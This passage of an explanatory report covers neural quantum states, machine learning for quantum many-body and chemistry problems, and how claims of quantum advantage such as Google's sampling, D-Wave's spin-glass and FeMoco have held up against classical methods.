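For two spins that have lower energy when they point in opposite directions, only the up-down and down-up states matter here. If their amplitudes are a and b, the energy in suitable units is −¼ + ab/(a² + b²). Guessing a = 1 and b = −½ gives −0.65. Changing b to −1 gives the exact answer, −0.75, which is the lowest possible energy. If a and b are both 1, their sizes are right but one sign is wrong, and the energy is +0.25, the highest possible. With many spins, getting the signs right is often the hardest part.

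For 50 spins the formula for E has far too many terms to add up, so the program estimates it by Monte Carlo sampling. It starts from some configuration, proposes a small change such as flipping one spin, and compares the squared amplitudes before and after. If the new one is larger, the program accepts the change. If the new one is, say, a third of the old one, it accepts with a probability of one third. After many such steps, configurations turn up as often as quantum mechanics says they should. For each sampled configuration s, the program calculates a local energy,

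E_loc(s) = Σ H(s, s′) ψ(s′)/ψ(s)

where the sum covers only the few configurations s′ that the interactions connect directly to s. The average of the local energies approaches E. In the two-spin example, the first guess gives a local energy of −0.5 for up-down, which comes up 80% of the time, and −1.25 for down-up, and these average to −0.65. With the exact wave function both local energies are −0.75. This gives physicists a useful check, since the spread of the local energies shrinks to zero as the network approaches an exact solution. It could be the wrong solution, though, because states above the ground state have zero spread too.

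In each round of training, the program draws samples, averages the local energies, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower that average. It then draws new samples from the altered network. Halving the random error takes four times as many samples.

Carleo and Troyer calculated the ground-state energy of an 80-spin chain to within about one part in a million, at the setting where the problem is hardest. Their energies for a 10 × 10 grid were better than any a comparable method had produced. They checked the chain against an exact solution and the grid against quantum Monte Carlo, an older classical technique, so ordinary computers could already solve both problems.

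### Magnets and electrons on a grid

The more interesting tests are problems where the older techniques work poorly. Quantum Monte Carlo adds up many contributions, and when some are positive and some negative, they nearly cancel and leave mostly noise. Physicists call this the sign problem. Tensor networks, the other main technique, work very well for chains but require much more computation in two dimensions as entanglement grows.

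The J₁–J₂ model of a magnet is hard to solve. Each spin on a square grid tries to point opposite to its nearest neighbours, with strength J₁, and opposite to its diagonal neighbours, with strength J₂, but it can't do both. When J₂ is about half of J₁, several kinds of order compete, and specialists argued for years over which one forms. *Neural quantum states in condensed matter* (Rigo, Wurst and colleagues, 2026) describes how neural networks helped settle the question. Nomura and Imada combined a small network with a more conventional wave function on grids of up to 18 × 18 spins. They found that a narrow range of J₂ produces a spin liquid, a state in which the spins never settle into a regular pattern. Larger networks with less physics built in later reached even lower energies.

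A training shortcut made those larger networks practical. The best way to update the weights involves solving a system of equations with one unknown per weight, so a million weights require a table of a trillion numbers. A method called minSR solves an equivalent system with one unknown per sample. With a thousand samples, the table shrinks to a million numbers.

The Fermi–Hubbard model (or Hubbard model) is harder because its electrons move. Physicists focus on the version with seven electrons for every eight sites and strong repulsion between electrons on the same site. This version resembles the cuprates, copper-based materials that superconduct at unusually high temperatures. If electrons can hop only to the nearest site, the networks and the older methods both predict that the missing electrons line up in stripes eight sites apart. According to Rigo and colleagues, the networks also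 reached the lowest energies so far, on grids of up to 16 × 16.

If electrons can also hop diagonally, the answer is less certain. *Solving the Hubbard model with Neural Quantum States* (2025) found stripes with one missing electron for every two sites along their length, in line with experiments on cuprates. *Superconductivity in the two-dimensional Hubbard model revealed by neural quantum states* (2025) found superconductivity. Rigo and colleagues note that such networks reach similar energies but give different kinds of ground state. The lowest energies to date come from a network with the symmetries of the grid built in, which also finds superconductivity. It handles grids of up to 24 × 24 sites, which have about 10³⁴⁷ configurations if the number of electrons is allowed to vary.

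This is strong evidence from classical computers that the model superconducts, but it isn't proof. A network can have almost exactly the right energy and still be wrong about other properties. In one comparison that Rigo and colleagues describe, two networks with nearly identical energies predicted different electron pairing, the property that matters for superconductivity. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers built in the symmetries.

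The variational principle shows which of two energies is better, but not how far the better one is from the truth, and for the Hubbard model on large grids nobody has an exact answer to compare with. In theory a large enough network can represent any wave function, but that doesn't establish how large the network has to be or whether training will find the right weights. For one type of network on J₁–J₂ magnets, the error fell steadily as researchers used more computing, but it fell more slowly the more the interactions conflicted. Halving the error takes four times as much computing if the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the computing used, but about a thousand times as much if it is inversely proportional to the tenth root.

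The quantum chemist Garnet Chan was nevertheless optimistic about the Hubbard model in *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* (2024). He pointed out that every proposed ground state has a short classical description. The uncertainty is about which of them has the slightly lower energy, and he thought a tenfold improvement in accuracy would probably resolve most of it.

### Following a system through time

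Spiropulu and Neven expected classical methods to fail mainly at dynamics, or how a system changes over time. Neural quantum states can simulate dynamics, in principle without any data. At each small time step, the program adjusts the network's weights to satisfy Schrödinger's equation, the basic law of motion in quantum mechanics, as closely as the network's design allows.

Errors accumulate when a neural network simulates motion. In a search for the ground state, later rounds of training can correct an earlier mistake, but a simulation of motion carries every mistake into the next step. The method therefore needs very precise samples and can only handle fairly small networks. Entanglement also tends to grow with time, which makes the wave function harder to compress as the errors build up.

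Even so, the systems that neural networks can simulate have grown quickly. In an early benchmark, Schmitt and Heyl used a network to follow a sudden change in a magnet of 10 × 10 spins for about as long as the best tensor-network methods of the time could, or longer. Rigo and colleagues cite recent work on a three-dimensional magnet with up to 1,000 spins. Both magnets are Ising models, which are among the simplest in quantum physics, although D-Wave's disputed claim of quantum advantage concerns the same family. The results don't show that a network could simulate the dense fusion plasma in Spiropulu and Neven's example.

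### How many examples are enough

Suppose a laboratory has measured a material at a few dozen settings, such as different pressures or interaction strengths, and wants to predict its properties at all the others. Huang, Kueng and colleagues proved in *Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems* (2021, published in *Science* in 2022) that a classical computer can learn to do this efficiently under certain conditions.

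The theorem assumes that the Hamiltonian changes smoothly with the settings, that particles interact only with others nearby, and that the energy gap between the ground state and the next state stays above some fixed value, however large the system gets. Together these assumptions keep the material within one phase, as water stays liquid between its freezing and boiling points, so its properties can't jump suddenly from one setting to the next. The property to be predicted must be a sum of terms that each involve only a few particles. The guarantee covers the average error over all settings, so some individual predictions could still be badly wrong.

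Each training example is a "classical shadow" of the ground state. To make one, an experimenter prepares the state many times and measures every qubit along a randomly chosen axis. With 500 repetitions on 51 atoms, the record takes up about 10 kilobytes, whereas the wave function has more than two quadrillion amplitudes. The shadow is enough to estimate any property that involves only a few particles at a time, though it doesn't contain everything about the state. For new settings, the program's prediction is a weighted combination of the shadows it already has.

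In the original theorem, the number of examples needed grows as m raised to a power of roughly 1/ε, where m is the number of settings and ε is the permitted squared error. If the power were exactly 1/ε, a material with 100 settings would need 10,000 examples for ε = 0.5 and 10²⁰ for ε = 0.1. Huang and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable without further assumptions.

In *Improved machine learning algorithm for predicting ground state properties*, Lewis, Huang and colleagues (2023) added the assumption that the particles' positions are known. In a material with a gap, distant parts barely affect each other, so a measurement in one place depends almost entirely on the settings nearby. The program can therefore learn a small rule for each neighbourhood and add up the results. In *Predicting Ground State Properties*, Wanner, Lewis and colleagues (2024) then removed the dependence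 on system size. In the table, n is the number of particles, and polylog(1/ε) is a fixed power of the logarithm of 1/ε.

| Theorem | Examples needed | Additional assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | m to a power of order 1/ε | none |
| Lewis and colleagues | log(n) × 2^polylog(1/ε) | known positions |
| Wanner and colleagues | 2^polylog(1/ε) for any n | known positions, plus either a property chosen in advance or restrictions on how the examples are drawn |

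For about 1,000 qubits, the last improvement reduces the data needed roughly tenfold. Wanner and colleagues also gave the first such guarantee for a neural network, although it assumes the training goes well. *Provably scalable learning from quantum many-body data via locality* (2025) identified another case in which the number of training examples doesn't grow with the system's size, namely quantum states that look the same from every position.

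These theorems narrow the search for a counterexample to Hassabis's conjecture. Huang and colleagues proved that a classical program without data cannot match their guarantee unless classical computers can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which hardly anyone believes. So a property can be hard to calculate and still be easy to learn. They also constructed an artificial family of materials, based on factoring, in which a quantum process can efficiently generate examples and a classical program that learns from them can do what one without data presumably can't. King's proposed test in *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* requires a signal that is typically hard to calculate, and he was right to say only that such a signal may defeat machine learning. Ground states within a single gapped phase are a poor place to look for a counterexample. Phase boundaries and dynamics are better candidates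 because the theorems don't cover them.

Huang doesn't think machine learning makes quantum computers unnecessary. He told Communications of the ACM that machine learning can emulate more quantum algorithms than classical methods that don't learn can, but not all of them.

### Where the examples come from

The theorems assume that the data already exist. In their tests, Huang and colleagues used 20 examples for a chain of 51 atoms and 90 for a two-dimensional magnet, and the predictions mostly matched the correct values well. But they generated the examples with a tensor-network program on a classical computer, which is possible only for systems that such programs can already handle.

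Domenico Di Sante and his colleagues at the Flatiron Institute in New York ran into the same limitation with a different approach. They used machine learning to compress a description of interacting electrons from 100,000 equations to four. But they first had to solve all 100,000, which took weeks of computing, according to Communications of the ACM.

In June 2026 researchers at IBM and their partners obtained training examples from a quantum computer (Jaderberg, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Learning ground state observables from quantum computing experiments*). They studied a two-dimensional magnet with 57 and with 115 qubits, varying only the relative strength of one part of the interaction. Approximating the ground state at 45 values of that strength took over eight hours on the quantum processor, followed by heavy classical processing. They then trained neural networks on the results.

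Within the range of the training data, the networks' predictions for held-out settings differed from the quantum data by at most about 2% for 57 qubits and less than 1% for 115. The data themselves typically differed from a reference calculation by 1% to 2%. When the researchers moved outside the training range towards a phase boundary, the difference between predictions and quantum data stayed below 4%. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the quantum data the networks were matching also become less accurate near the boundary, with an energy error larger than the gap to the next state.

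The reference calculation was also classical, so the experiment shows that the procedure works on real quantum hardware at a respectable size, but it did not predict anything previously out of reach. Quantum computers may not always be able to supply the data either. Wanner and colleagues point out that finding the ground state from the Hamiltonian alone is, in the worst case, too hard even for quantum computers.

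### Networks trained on approximate chemistry

Most computational chemists use density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the full wave function with the electron density, the amount of negative charge at each point in space. The wave function of ten electrons depends on 30 coordinates, while their density depends on only three. DFT is exact in principle, but one ingredient, the exchange-correlation functional, is unknown, and for decades chemists have designed approximations to it by hand.

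Luise, Huang and Vogels (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained a network to supply that ingredient. Their functional, Skala, has an error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole on GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemistry problems, and is more accurate than the best hybrid functionals. Microsoft's *About Skala* says that the training data included around 150,000 molecular structures with energies from much more accurate wave-function methods, and that Skala needs about a tenth of the computation of a hybrid functional. For the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms, the error is about 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for "chemical accuracy". An error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed about fivefold at room temperature, while an error of 2.8 changes it more than a hundredfold.

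The updated Skala-1.1 ranks first in 32 of the 55 sets, according to Microsoft's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT*. However, Microsoft described the original Skala as suitable for molecules made of main-group elements, such as carbon and oxygen, and planned to add transition metals and crystals later. Transition metals, which include the iron and molybdenum in FeMoco, often produce strongly correlated electrons. In August 2026 the developers were still planning to extend Skala to solids and liquids, according to The Quantum Insider's *Microsoft's Skala AI Model Joins CP2K to Improve Quantum Mechanical Simulations*.

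A learned force field predicts the energy and the force on each atom directly from the atoms' positions, without modeling the electrons. A simulation can then use those forces to move the atoms. In drug design, Chan estimates that calculating how tightly a drug binds to a protein takes about 100 million evaluations of the energy and forces. Finishing in a day requires each evaluation to take about a millisecond, and DFT is far too slow for that.

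One of the most accurate force fields, UMA-M-1.1, has 1.4 billion parameters. *DPA4* (2026) gives its average error as 1.14 kilocalories per mole for energies and 0.14 kilocalories per mole per ångström for forces, on molecules whose mix of elements was not in the training data. The training data set, OMol25, contains about 100 million DFT calculations, and training the previous version of the model took 129,024 GPU-hours, or nearly fifteen years on a single chip. However, the computing required is falling. The same paper presents a model with only 5.1 million parameters that has an energy error of 1.45 kilocalories per mole, the same as a competitor with 150 million parameters, and a smaller force error. Chemists can also use such force fields to find the path a reaction takes, and *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026)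 uses five freely available ones for this.

All of these errors are measured against DFT, not experiments. A force field that matched DFT perfectly would run a thousand times faster but would repeat DFT's mistakes. These models are therefore excellent evidence that AI can make ordinary chemistry calculations much faster, but very weak evidence about strongly correlated electrons.

### Does chemistry need quantum computers?

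Carleo argued in a November 2024 MIT Technology Review article, *Why AI could eat quantum computing's lunch*, that most problems in chemistry will not need a quantum computer. He is not a neutral judge, because he co-invented neural quantum states.

Chan had given a physical reason for thinking so a few months earlier. Chemists can talk about what a given atom in a molecule does because distant parts of the molecule don't radically change its behavior. Quantum effects such as entanglement fade over short distances, and at room temperature all but the lightest nuclei behave almost like classical objects. Chan describes this as chemists' intuition. It isn't a theorem, but it suggests that a typical chemical problem breaks up into pieces that a classical computer can manage. In drug binding, for example, DFT usually gets the energies right, and the difficulty is that there are so many to calculate,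 so a quantum computer that took an hour to calculate one energy very accurately wouldn't help.

*Quantum Vs. Classical AI Computing* (Baker, 2024) collected replies to the article. Chris Ballance, head of the quantum computing company Oxford Ionics, said that AI and quantum computers solve different types of problem, and that AI is subject to the limits of the classical machines it runs on. Yuval Boger of QuEra, which also builds quantum computers, conceded that AI was the more practical choice for many industries in the short term. He said AI still struggled with high-temperature superconductors, but that the quantum advantage there would remain theoretical until the hardware grew. Stefan Leichenauer of SandboxAQ thought the article summed up the situation quite well. He expected quantum computers to handle only "the hardest parts of the hardest problems", and said nobody knew how many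 of those had any practical use.

Two years later, Boger's example looks weaker. Neural networks now produce the best energies for the Hubbard model, which physicists study mainly because of those superconductors. But the model leaves out most of the chemistry of the real materials, and Rigo and colleagues still list more realistic models of cuprates among the problems that need better methods. Carleo's claim was about most of chemistry, and progress in functionals and force fields has helped his case there. Neither he nor his critics specified what fraction of chemistry counts as "most".

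Strong correlation is also a problem for quantum computers. Phase estimation, the standard quantum algorithm for finding a molecule's energy, has to start from a state that already resembles the ground state. *On the feasibility of performing quantum chemistry calculations on quantum computers* (2023) tested starting states from several of the best classical methods and found that the resemblance shrinks exponentially as the system grows, which lowers the chance of success. For a large enough molecule, chemists who lack a good classical approximation may also lack a usable starting state for the quantum algorithm.

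## How have claims that only a quantum computer could do a task held up?

For most of the past decade, quantum computing researchers' standard example of a molecule that would need a quantum computer was FeMoco, the metal cluster in a bacterial enzyme that makes ammonia. In January 2026 chemists calculated the energy of the usual FeMoco model on ordinary computers. By then classical methods had also caught up with a quantum algorithm for recommending products, with Google's first claim of quantum advantage, and with much of a newer claim by the company D-Wave. Two later results from Google still stood at the end of 2025. People designed the successful classical methods, and AI had little part in any of them.

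### Recommending products

In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum recommendation algorithm. They claimed that its running time grew much more slowly than that of the classical methods known then, but they did not estimate how many years a classical computer would take. The running time of those classical methods grew with a power of the number of possible customer-product pairs, while the quantum algorithm's grew with a power of that number's logarithm. A shop with a million customers and a million products has a trillion possible pairs, and the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40.

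Scott Aaronson suggested that Ewin Tang, then his student, prove that no classical algorithm could do as well as the quantum one. Tang instead found a classical algorithm that could. The first version was too slow to use because its running time contained very high powers of quantities other than input size, such as the desired accuracy. But the claimed exponential advantage was about how running time grows with input size, and Tang's result eliminated that advantage without help from AI.

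### Google's 10,000 years

In October 2019 Google reported that its 53-qubit Sycamore chip had drawn a million samples from a random circuit in 200 seconds. Google estimated that Summit, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would need 10,000 years for the same task.

IBM, which had built Summit, replied that the machine could do the job in two and a half days, less than a millionth of Google's estimate for the same computer. Google had assumed that the full wave function would not fit on Summit. The wave function's 2⁵³ amplitudes take up about 72 petabytes, more than the computer's memory could hold, but IBM proposed using the hard disks as well, though it never ran the calculation.

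Later groups used tensor networks, which treat the circuit as a network of small tables of numbers to be multiplied together. The order of multiplication doesn't change the answer, but it can greatly change the amount of work. Suppose tables A and C each have 10 rows and 1,000 columns, and table B has 1,000 rows and 10 columns. Multiplying A by B and then the result by C takes 200,000 multiplications, while multiplying B by C first takes 20 million. A circuit contains hundreds of tables, so a program that finds a good order can save far more. It also helped that Sycamore was very noisy. Only about 0.2% of its output carried the right signal, so a classical program didn't need to be more accurate than that.

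In 2021 a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced samples comparable to Sycamore's in about 15 hours on 512 graphics chips. In 2024 another Chinese group used 1,432 graphics chips to do it about seven times faster than Sycamore. AI companies use the same chips, but the programs involved no machine learning.

Google's estimate was wrong, but the sampling task gets exponentially harder for classical computers as the circuit grows. Garnet Chan, whose group later did the FeMoco calculation, points out in Quantum Frontiers' *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* that the classical simulations mostly used brute force. Better quantum chips soon outperformed them.

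### D-Wave's million years

D-Wave builds quantum annealers, which work differently from Google's chips. A strong magnetic field first holds all the qubits in superposition. The machine then weakens the field while strengthening the links between qubits, and reads out which way each qubit points. In the experiment, the links had random strengths and signs, so no arrangement of the qubits could satisfy all of them. Physicists call such a system a spin glass.

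In March 2025, D-Wave's researchers reported in *Science* that they had simulated spin glasses in four layouts, and that no classical method they tried could match the largest simulations. They estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need nearly a million years to run those, according to ForkLog. D-Wave physicist Andrew King called the result the first quantum advantage "on a problem of scientific interest" in Scientific American's *Controversial ‘Quantum Advantage’ Claim Made by Computing Firm D-Wave*. Daniel Lidar, an outside physicist, agreed that the simulations were beyond current classical methods, though Science News' *A quantum computing milestone is immediately challenged by a supercomputer* notes that he works with a D-Wave device.

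Joseph Tindall and his colleagues at the Flatiron Institute in New York posted a reply using classical computers the same month, *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (2025). They gave each qubit its own small table of numbers and linked the tables in the same pattern as the qubits. Combining all the tables exactly would take too long, so they used belief propagation, an algorithm from the 1980s. The program repeatedly passes short summaries between neighbouring tables until the summaries stop changing. The result is approximate, but the method needs little computing power, and Tindall ran many of the first calculations on a laptop. According to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of the dispute, the computation needed for some classes of system grows only in proportion to the number of qubits, for an experiment of fixed length.

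*Science* published the reply in May 2026. The institute's parent organisation, the Simons Foundation, announced it in *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of ‘Quantum Supremacy,’ Opens New Research Directions* (2026). D-Wave disputes that its claim was overturned. In *Comment on* (2025), a short response to Tindall's paper, its researchers had argued that the classical results narrow their claim without refuting it. They said Tindall's group had simulated only some of the layouts and conditions, whereas the annealer had run for up to 40 nanoseconds and its samples could be used to estimate any property of the final state. According to Quantum Computing Report, D-Wave repeated the argument in 2026 and added that the classical method doesn't scale to the hardest cases.

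The hardest case for Tindall's method is the biclique, a layout with so many connections between distant qubits that a network of small tables no longer fits it. In September 2026, another Flatiron physicist simulated all four layouts in *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, 2026). The paper follows the system through time with the same procedure as neural quantum states, but replaces the neural network with a hand-designed formula built from pairs and groups of four spins. For runs of 7 and 20 nanoseconds, the errors were about as small as the annealer's, mostly around 5%, at sizes where a reliable reference exists. For a biclique of 72 spins, where no other method of this type works, the results agreed closely with D-Wave's data. The formula did worse on larger versions of one three-dimensional layout, with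 which Tindall's group had also had the most trouble.

The estimate of a million years no longer holds for much of what D-Wave did, but it has not been fully overturned, because Wiersema's work used small bicliques and runs shorter than D-Wave's longest.

AI contributed little. Belief propagation is common in AI, but here it did not learn from data. D-Wave's team had tested neural quantum states among the classical competitors. Wiersema reports that one network reproduced the two-dimensional layout but was difficult to train at larger sizes. Even Giuseppe Carleo, who co-invented these networks, used a simpler hand-designed wave function in his reply to D-Wave, *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics* (2025).

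### How nitrogenase became a test

FeMoco is part of the enzyme nitrogenase, which Chan had been studying for more than a decade by 2011. That year Microsoft, which was looking for uses for quantum computers, invited him to a meeting, and he gave a talk on the enzyme. In 2017 Microsoft researchers and the chemist Markus Reiher proposed nitrogenase as a target for quantum computers, arguing that they could work out how the enzyme's reaction proceeds, which classical computers had failed to do, and that the answer would be scientifically and economically valuable. Chan doesn't know how much his talk influenced the proposal, according to Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required*.

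They also set a definite task, to calculate the ground-state energy of a model of FeMoco to chemical accuracy (within 1 kilocalorie per mole). The model has 54 orbitals, each able to hold one spin-up and one spin-down electron, so it needs 108 qubits.

Chan's group reported in 2019 that standard methods could solve the Microsoft model in a few hours on a laptop. FeMoco is difficult because its iron atoms have many unpaired electrons, but the model's ground state had none. The group then built a more realistic model with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which needs 152 qubits. Most later estimates of what a quantum computer would need for FeMoco use this version, which Chan's group later solved too.

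Passing it took several years. One of the better classical calculations on the new model still had an estimated error of about 63 kilocalories per mole. In December 2025, *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* still listed FeMoco's electronic structure among the problems that the best classical algorithms and supercomputers could not solve. Chan's group published its solution the following month.

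### Choosing among 78,750 starting points

The full wave function of the 76-orbital model has about 3.6 × 10³⁵ amplitudes. In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) found that each of the model's low-energy states is close to a single arrangement of the electrons. Researchers had feared that the ground state would be a complicated mixture of a great many arrangements. The hard part is finding which of the many candidates has the lowest energy.

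There are 78,750 candidate starting points. Each of the seven iron atoms acts like a magnet pointing up or down, and 35 patterns are compatible with the known total spin. For each pattern, there are 18 ways to choose which three iron atoms hold an extra electron, and each extra electron can go into any of five orbitals. The total is therefore 35 × 18 × 5 × 5 × 5.

The chemists ran a quick, crude calculation from every one of them and kept the 24 best for each pattern, or 840 in all. They ranked these with a more accurate method, then used an even better one on the most promising and narrowed them to three. They ran the most computationally demanding calculations only on those three.

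They used two methods for this. One, coupled cluster theory, starts from a single simple arrangement of electrons and adds corrections for two electrons moving to other orbitals at once, then three, then four. Including enough electrons makes the answer exact, but each level takes much more computation than the one before. The group could include four-electron corrections for at most 54 of the 76 orbitals, and estimated the rest. The method fails if it starts from the wrong arrangement, which is why the ranking mattered so much.

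Chan has spent much of his career on a method called the density matrix renormalization group, or DMRG. It arranges the orbitals in a chain and describes the wave function by a chain of tables, a simple kind of tensor network. A number called the bond dimension, D, limits the entanglement between the two sides of any cut through the chain. At D = 1 there is no entanglement, and as D grows the calculated energy approaches the exact energy from above.

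Earlier DMRG calculations on such clusters had made spin-up and spin-down electrons share one set of orbitals. Zhai and colleagues gave each kind its own set, which helped both methods. Unlike the true ground state, the resulting state has no definite total spin, but they expected this to change the energy by less than 1 kilocalorie per mole. The state also contains much less entanglement, so DMRG needs a smaller D to describe it.

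Even at D = 18,000, the largest value they tried, the DMRG energy was 8.8 kilocalories per mole above their final estimate, which they got by fitting a curve to twelve smaller calculations and extending it to infinite D. The coupled cluster result also needed extrapolation, including a correction for five or more electrons that they scaled up from a molecule with two iron atoms. DMRG gave −22,140.4101 hartrees (the unit of energy in such calculations) and coupled cluster gave −22,140.4111, a difference of about 0.6 kilocalories per mole.

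The group averaged the results and put the uncertainty at ±0.31 kilocalories per mole. But no theory guarantees that the extrapolations are right, and a more cautious reading of the same numbers gives ±1.25, slightly more than the task allows. The agreement between the two methods is still good evidence because DMRG works less well with entanglement, while coupled cluster works less well with states far from the starting arrangement. Quanta Magazine reported that the energy also matched experiment, but Zhai and colleagues describe this total energy as impossible to measure physically.

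### Neural networks on the same model

People developed both methods and the ranking procedure, and no stage of the energy calculation used a trained model. Chemists have since tried neural networks on FeMoco, with mixed results. In April 2026, Li, Wu and colleagues applied a neural quantum state to the 76-orbital model (*Spin-adapted neural-network backflow for symmetry-preserving simulations of strongly correlated electrons*). With 1.6 million adjustable numbers, it reached a lower energy than an earlier DMRG calculation with more than a billion. But that DMRG calculation had kept the total spin exact, which makes the calculation harder. The network's energy is still about 22 kilocalories per mole above the January estimate.

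They also found that an ordinary network, without the correct spin built in, reached the same energy but represented the wrong kind of state. Its value for the square of the total spin was off by 11.3 from the correct value of 3.75.

A larger attempt followed in November. It combined another classical method with QiankunNet, a neural quantum state. *Scaling Neural Network Quantum States for Ab Initio Quantum Chemistry* (2026) describes QiankunNet as based on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The calculation took an hour and three quarters on 1,280 supercomputer nodes, or about 1.4 million core-hours. Neural networks may therefore become competitive on FeMoco, but the model was first solved without them.

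### Does one molecule settle anything?

James Whitfield, a quantum computing theorist at Dartmouth College, told Quanta Magazine that twenty years of work will solve almost any single optimization problem, and that solving one molecule doesn't show whether the solution will transfer to others. He also said nobody expected quantum computers to outperform classical ones at calculating a single ground-state energy. He thinks their advantage is likely to be in modelling how a system changes over time.

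The objection about transfer is serious. Chan answers that a similar strategy has worked on iron–sulfur clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms, and that FeMoco has more transition metals than any other enzyme cofactor. Biology therefore has no endless series of larger clusters on which the method might fail. Whitfield's other point, that the advantage lies in dynamics, may be right, but it fits the history less well. The 2017 proposal was to calculate exactly this kind of energy, and many papers on quantum algorithms continued to use it as their target.

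Some quantum researchers no longer use FeMoco to demonstrate quantum advantage. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026) instead treats the molecule as a benchmark for comparing quantum algorithms. Its main estimate is 6,808 qubits and 23.6 hours for the original 54-orbital model, which a laptop can solve in a few hours.

The January calculation covers only the enzyme's resting state, before the reaction begins. Since 1984 most chemists have assumed that the reaction goes through about eight intermediate steps, but nobody has proved it, and each intermediate state needs its own calculations. "We're not even close to achieving the holy grail of this," Daniel Suess, a chemist at MIT, told Quanta. The three remaining candidates for the ground state also have the same energy to within the margin of error, so it isn't certain which is correct.

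The model leaves out the surrounding protein's movements and most of the molecule's orbitals. When Zhai and colleagues added these in simpler calculations with up to 404 orbitals, the overall pattern of low-energy states stayed much the same. They conclude that methods requiring less computation may be enough to study the reaction, and suggest combining the results with machine learning. AI could therefore play a larger role in the next stage than in this one.

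The economic argument for studying nitrogenase, that copying the enzyme would save a great deal of energy in making fertiliser, was also weaker than it looked. People assumed this because industry makes ammonia at high temperature and pressure, while bacteria make it in ordinary soil. Chan explains on Quantum Frontiers that most of the energy goes into breaking the strong bond between nitrogen atoms, which every method has to do. Bacteria arguably use more energy than a modern factory.

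### What a quantum computer could charge

If a quantum computer and a classical computer can both solve a problem, the cheaper one is the better choice. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (November 2026), Koh, Gratsea and colleagues compared the costs for seven molecular models. For each model, they divided the estimated cost of the classical computing by the number of hours the quantum computer would need. This gave a break-even price, the most that an hour on the quantum computer could cost before the classical calculation became cheaper.

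For FeMoco, the quantum computer would need about 33 hours, and the break-even price was between $721 and $12,114 per hour. The reference price of $7,000 falls inside that range, so either machine could be cheaper. For the other six models, the classical computer was clearly cheaper, since the highest break-even price among them was $1,388.

The FeMoco range is wide because the classical runs stopped well short of the required accuracy. The researchers had to extrapolate how much more computing the method would need, and different curves fitted to the same points gave very different estimates. They used a different classical method from Chan's group. The table prices both sets of calculations at the same cloud rate, 4.125 cents per core-hour, and the quantum computer at $7,000 per hour.

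| Way of calculating FeMoco's energy | Computing needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, lowest extrapolation | 0.6 million core-hours | $24,000 |
| Zhai and colleagues' DMRG, as they ran it | 2.8 million core-hours | $114,000 |
| Quantum computer at $7,000 per hour | 33 hours | $232,000 |
| Koh and colleagues, highest extrapolation | 9.7 million core-hours | $401,000 |
| Zhai and colleagues' DMRG without extrapolating the energy | 4.1 billion core-hours | $168 million |

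The last row shows what the classical result still lacks. If chemists accept an extrapolated energy, as they often do, the calculation costs about half as much as on the hypothetical quantum computer. If they require a DMRG calculation that gets within 1 kilocalorie per mole without extrapolation, it costs hundreds of times more. A quantum computer's margin of error would also be better understood, provided it starts from a good enough approximation of the ground state.

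The $7,000 is the least reliable number in the comparison. It is today's price for an hour on a 36-qubit machine from IonQ, while the FeMoco calculation would need between 6 and 16 million physical qubits. Koh and colleagues call it optimistic to assume the same price for the larger machine. If the price were much higher, the classical computer would be cheaper across their whole FeMoco range.

They also found that a molecule's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. The break-even price was about $170 for an iron–sulfur cluster with 36 orbitals, but 11 cents for a ruthenium catalyst with 100. The larger molecule is much easier for a classical computer because its electrons are less strongly correlated.

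### Claims that still stood at the end of 2025

In 2024 Google repeated its sampling experiment on a newer chip, which finished in minutes. Google estimated that the best classical computers would need 10²⁵ years. This estimate also depends on the classical methods known at the time, but the margin is far larger than in 2019. Even if the estimate were too high by a factor of about a million, as large as the error IBM found, classical computers would still need 10¹⁹ years. Complexity theory also supports the claim. If a classical computer could efficiently draw such samples, a hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which hardly any computer scientists expect. However, that argument is weaker for real chips, which are noisy, than for circuits without noise.

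Nobody can efficiently check such samples, so Google also looked for a quantum result that another machine could reproduce. In 2025 it measured out-of-time-order correlators, which show how a small disturbance spreads. The chip runs a random circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, and runs the circuit backwards. A second, distant qubit returns to its starting state unless the disturbance reached it. Averaging over many runs gives a stable number.

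A version that goes forwards and backwards twice is harder to simulate. The many routes by which the disturbance can spread interfere with one another, and a classical program that leaves them out gets the wrong answer. Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would take roughly three years to do what Google's chip does in two hours, or about 13,000 times as long.

*Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* treated both results as sound in December 2025. The correlator result is more useful, and it concerns dynamics, where Whitfield expects quantum computers to do best. But a better classical method could more easily overturn it. IBM's reply in 2019 cut Google's estimate of the classical running time by a factor about a hundred times larger than the entire advantage claimed for the correlator result, so a much smaller improvement than IBM's would close the gap.

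Companies still make such claims. In 2026 BlueQubit, a quantum software company, said it had helped Qedma, IBM and the Japanese research institute RIKEN simulate a rhythmically driven material, a task it said was beyond the most powerful classical computers. Judging these claims takes time. D-Wave's draft paper had been public for about a year before Tindall's group posted its reply.

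## Has AI changed how long RSA encryption will last?

In August 1977 Scientific American printed a coded message and offered $100 to the first reader who could decipher it. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT had encrypted it with their new method, RSA, and deciphering it meant factoring a 129-digit number. Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about that length would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 a group of volunteers factored the number in eight months.

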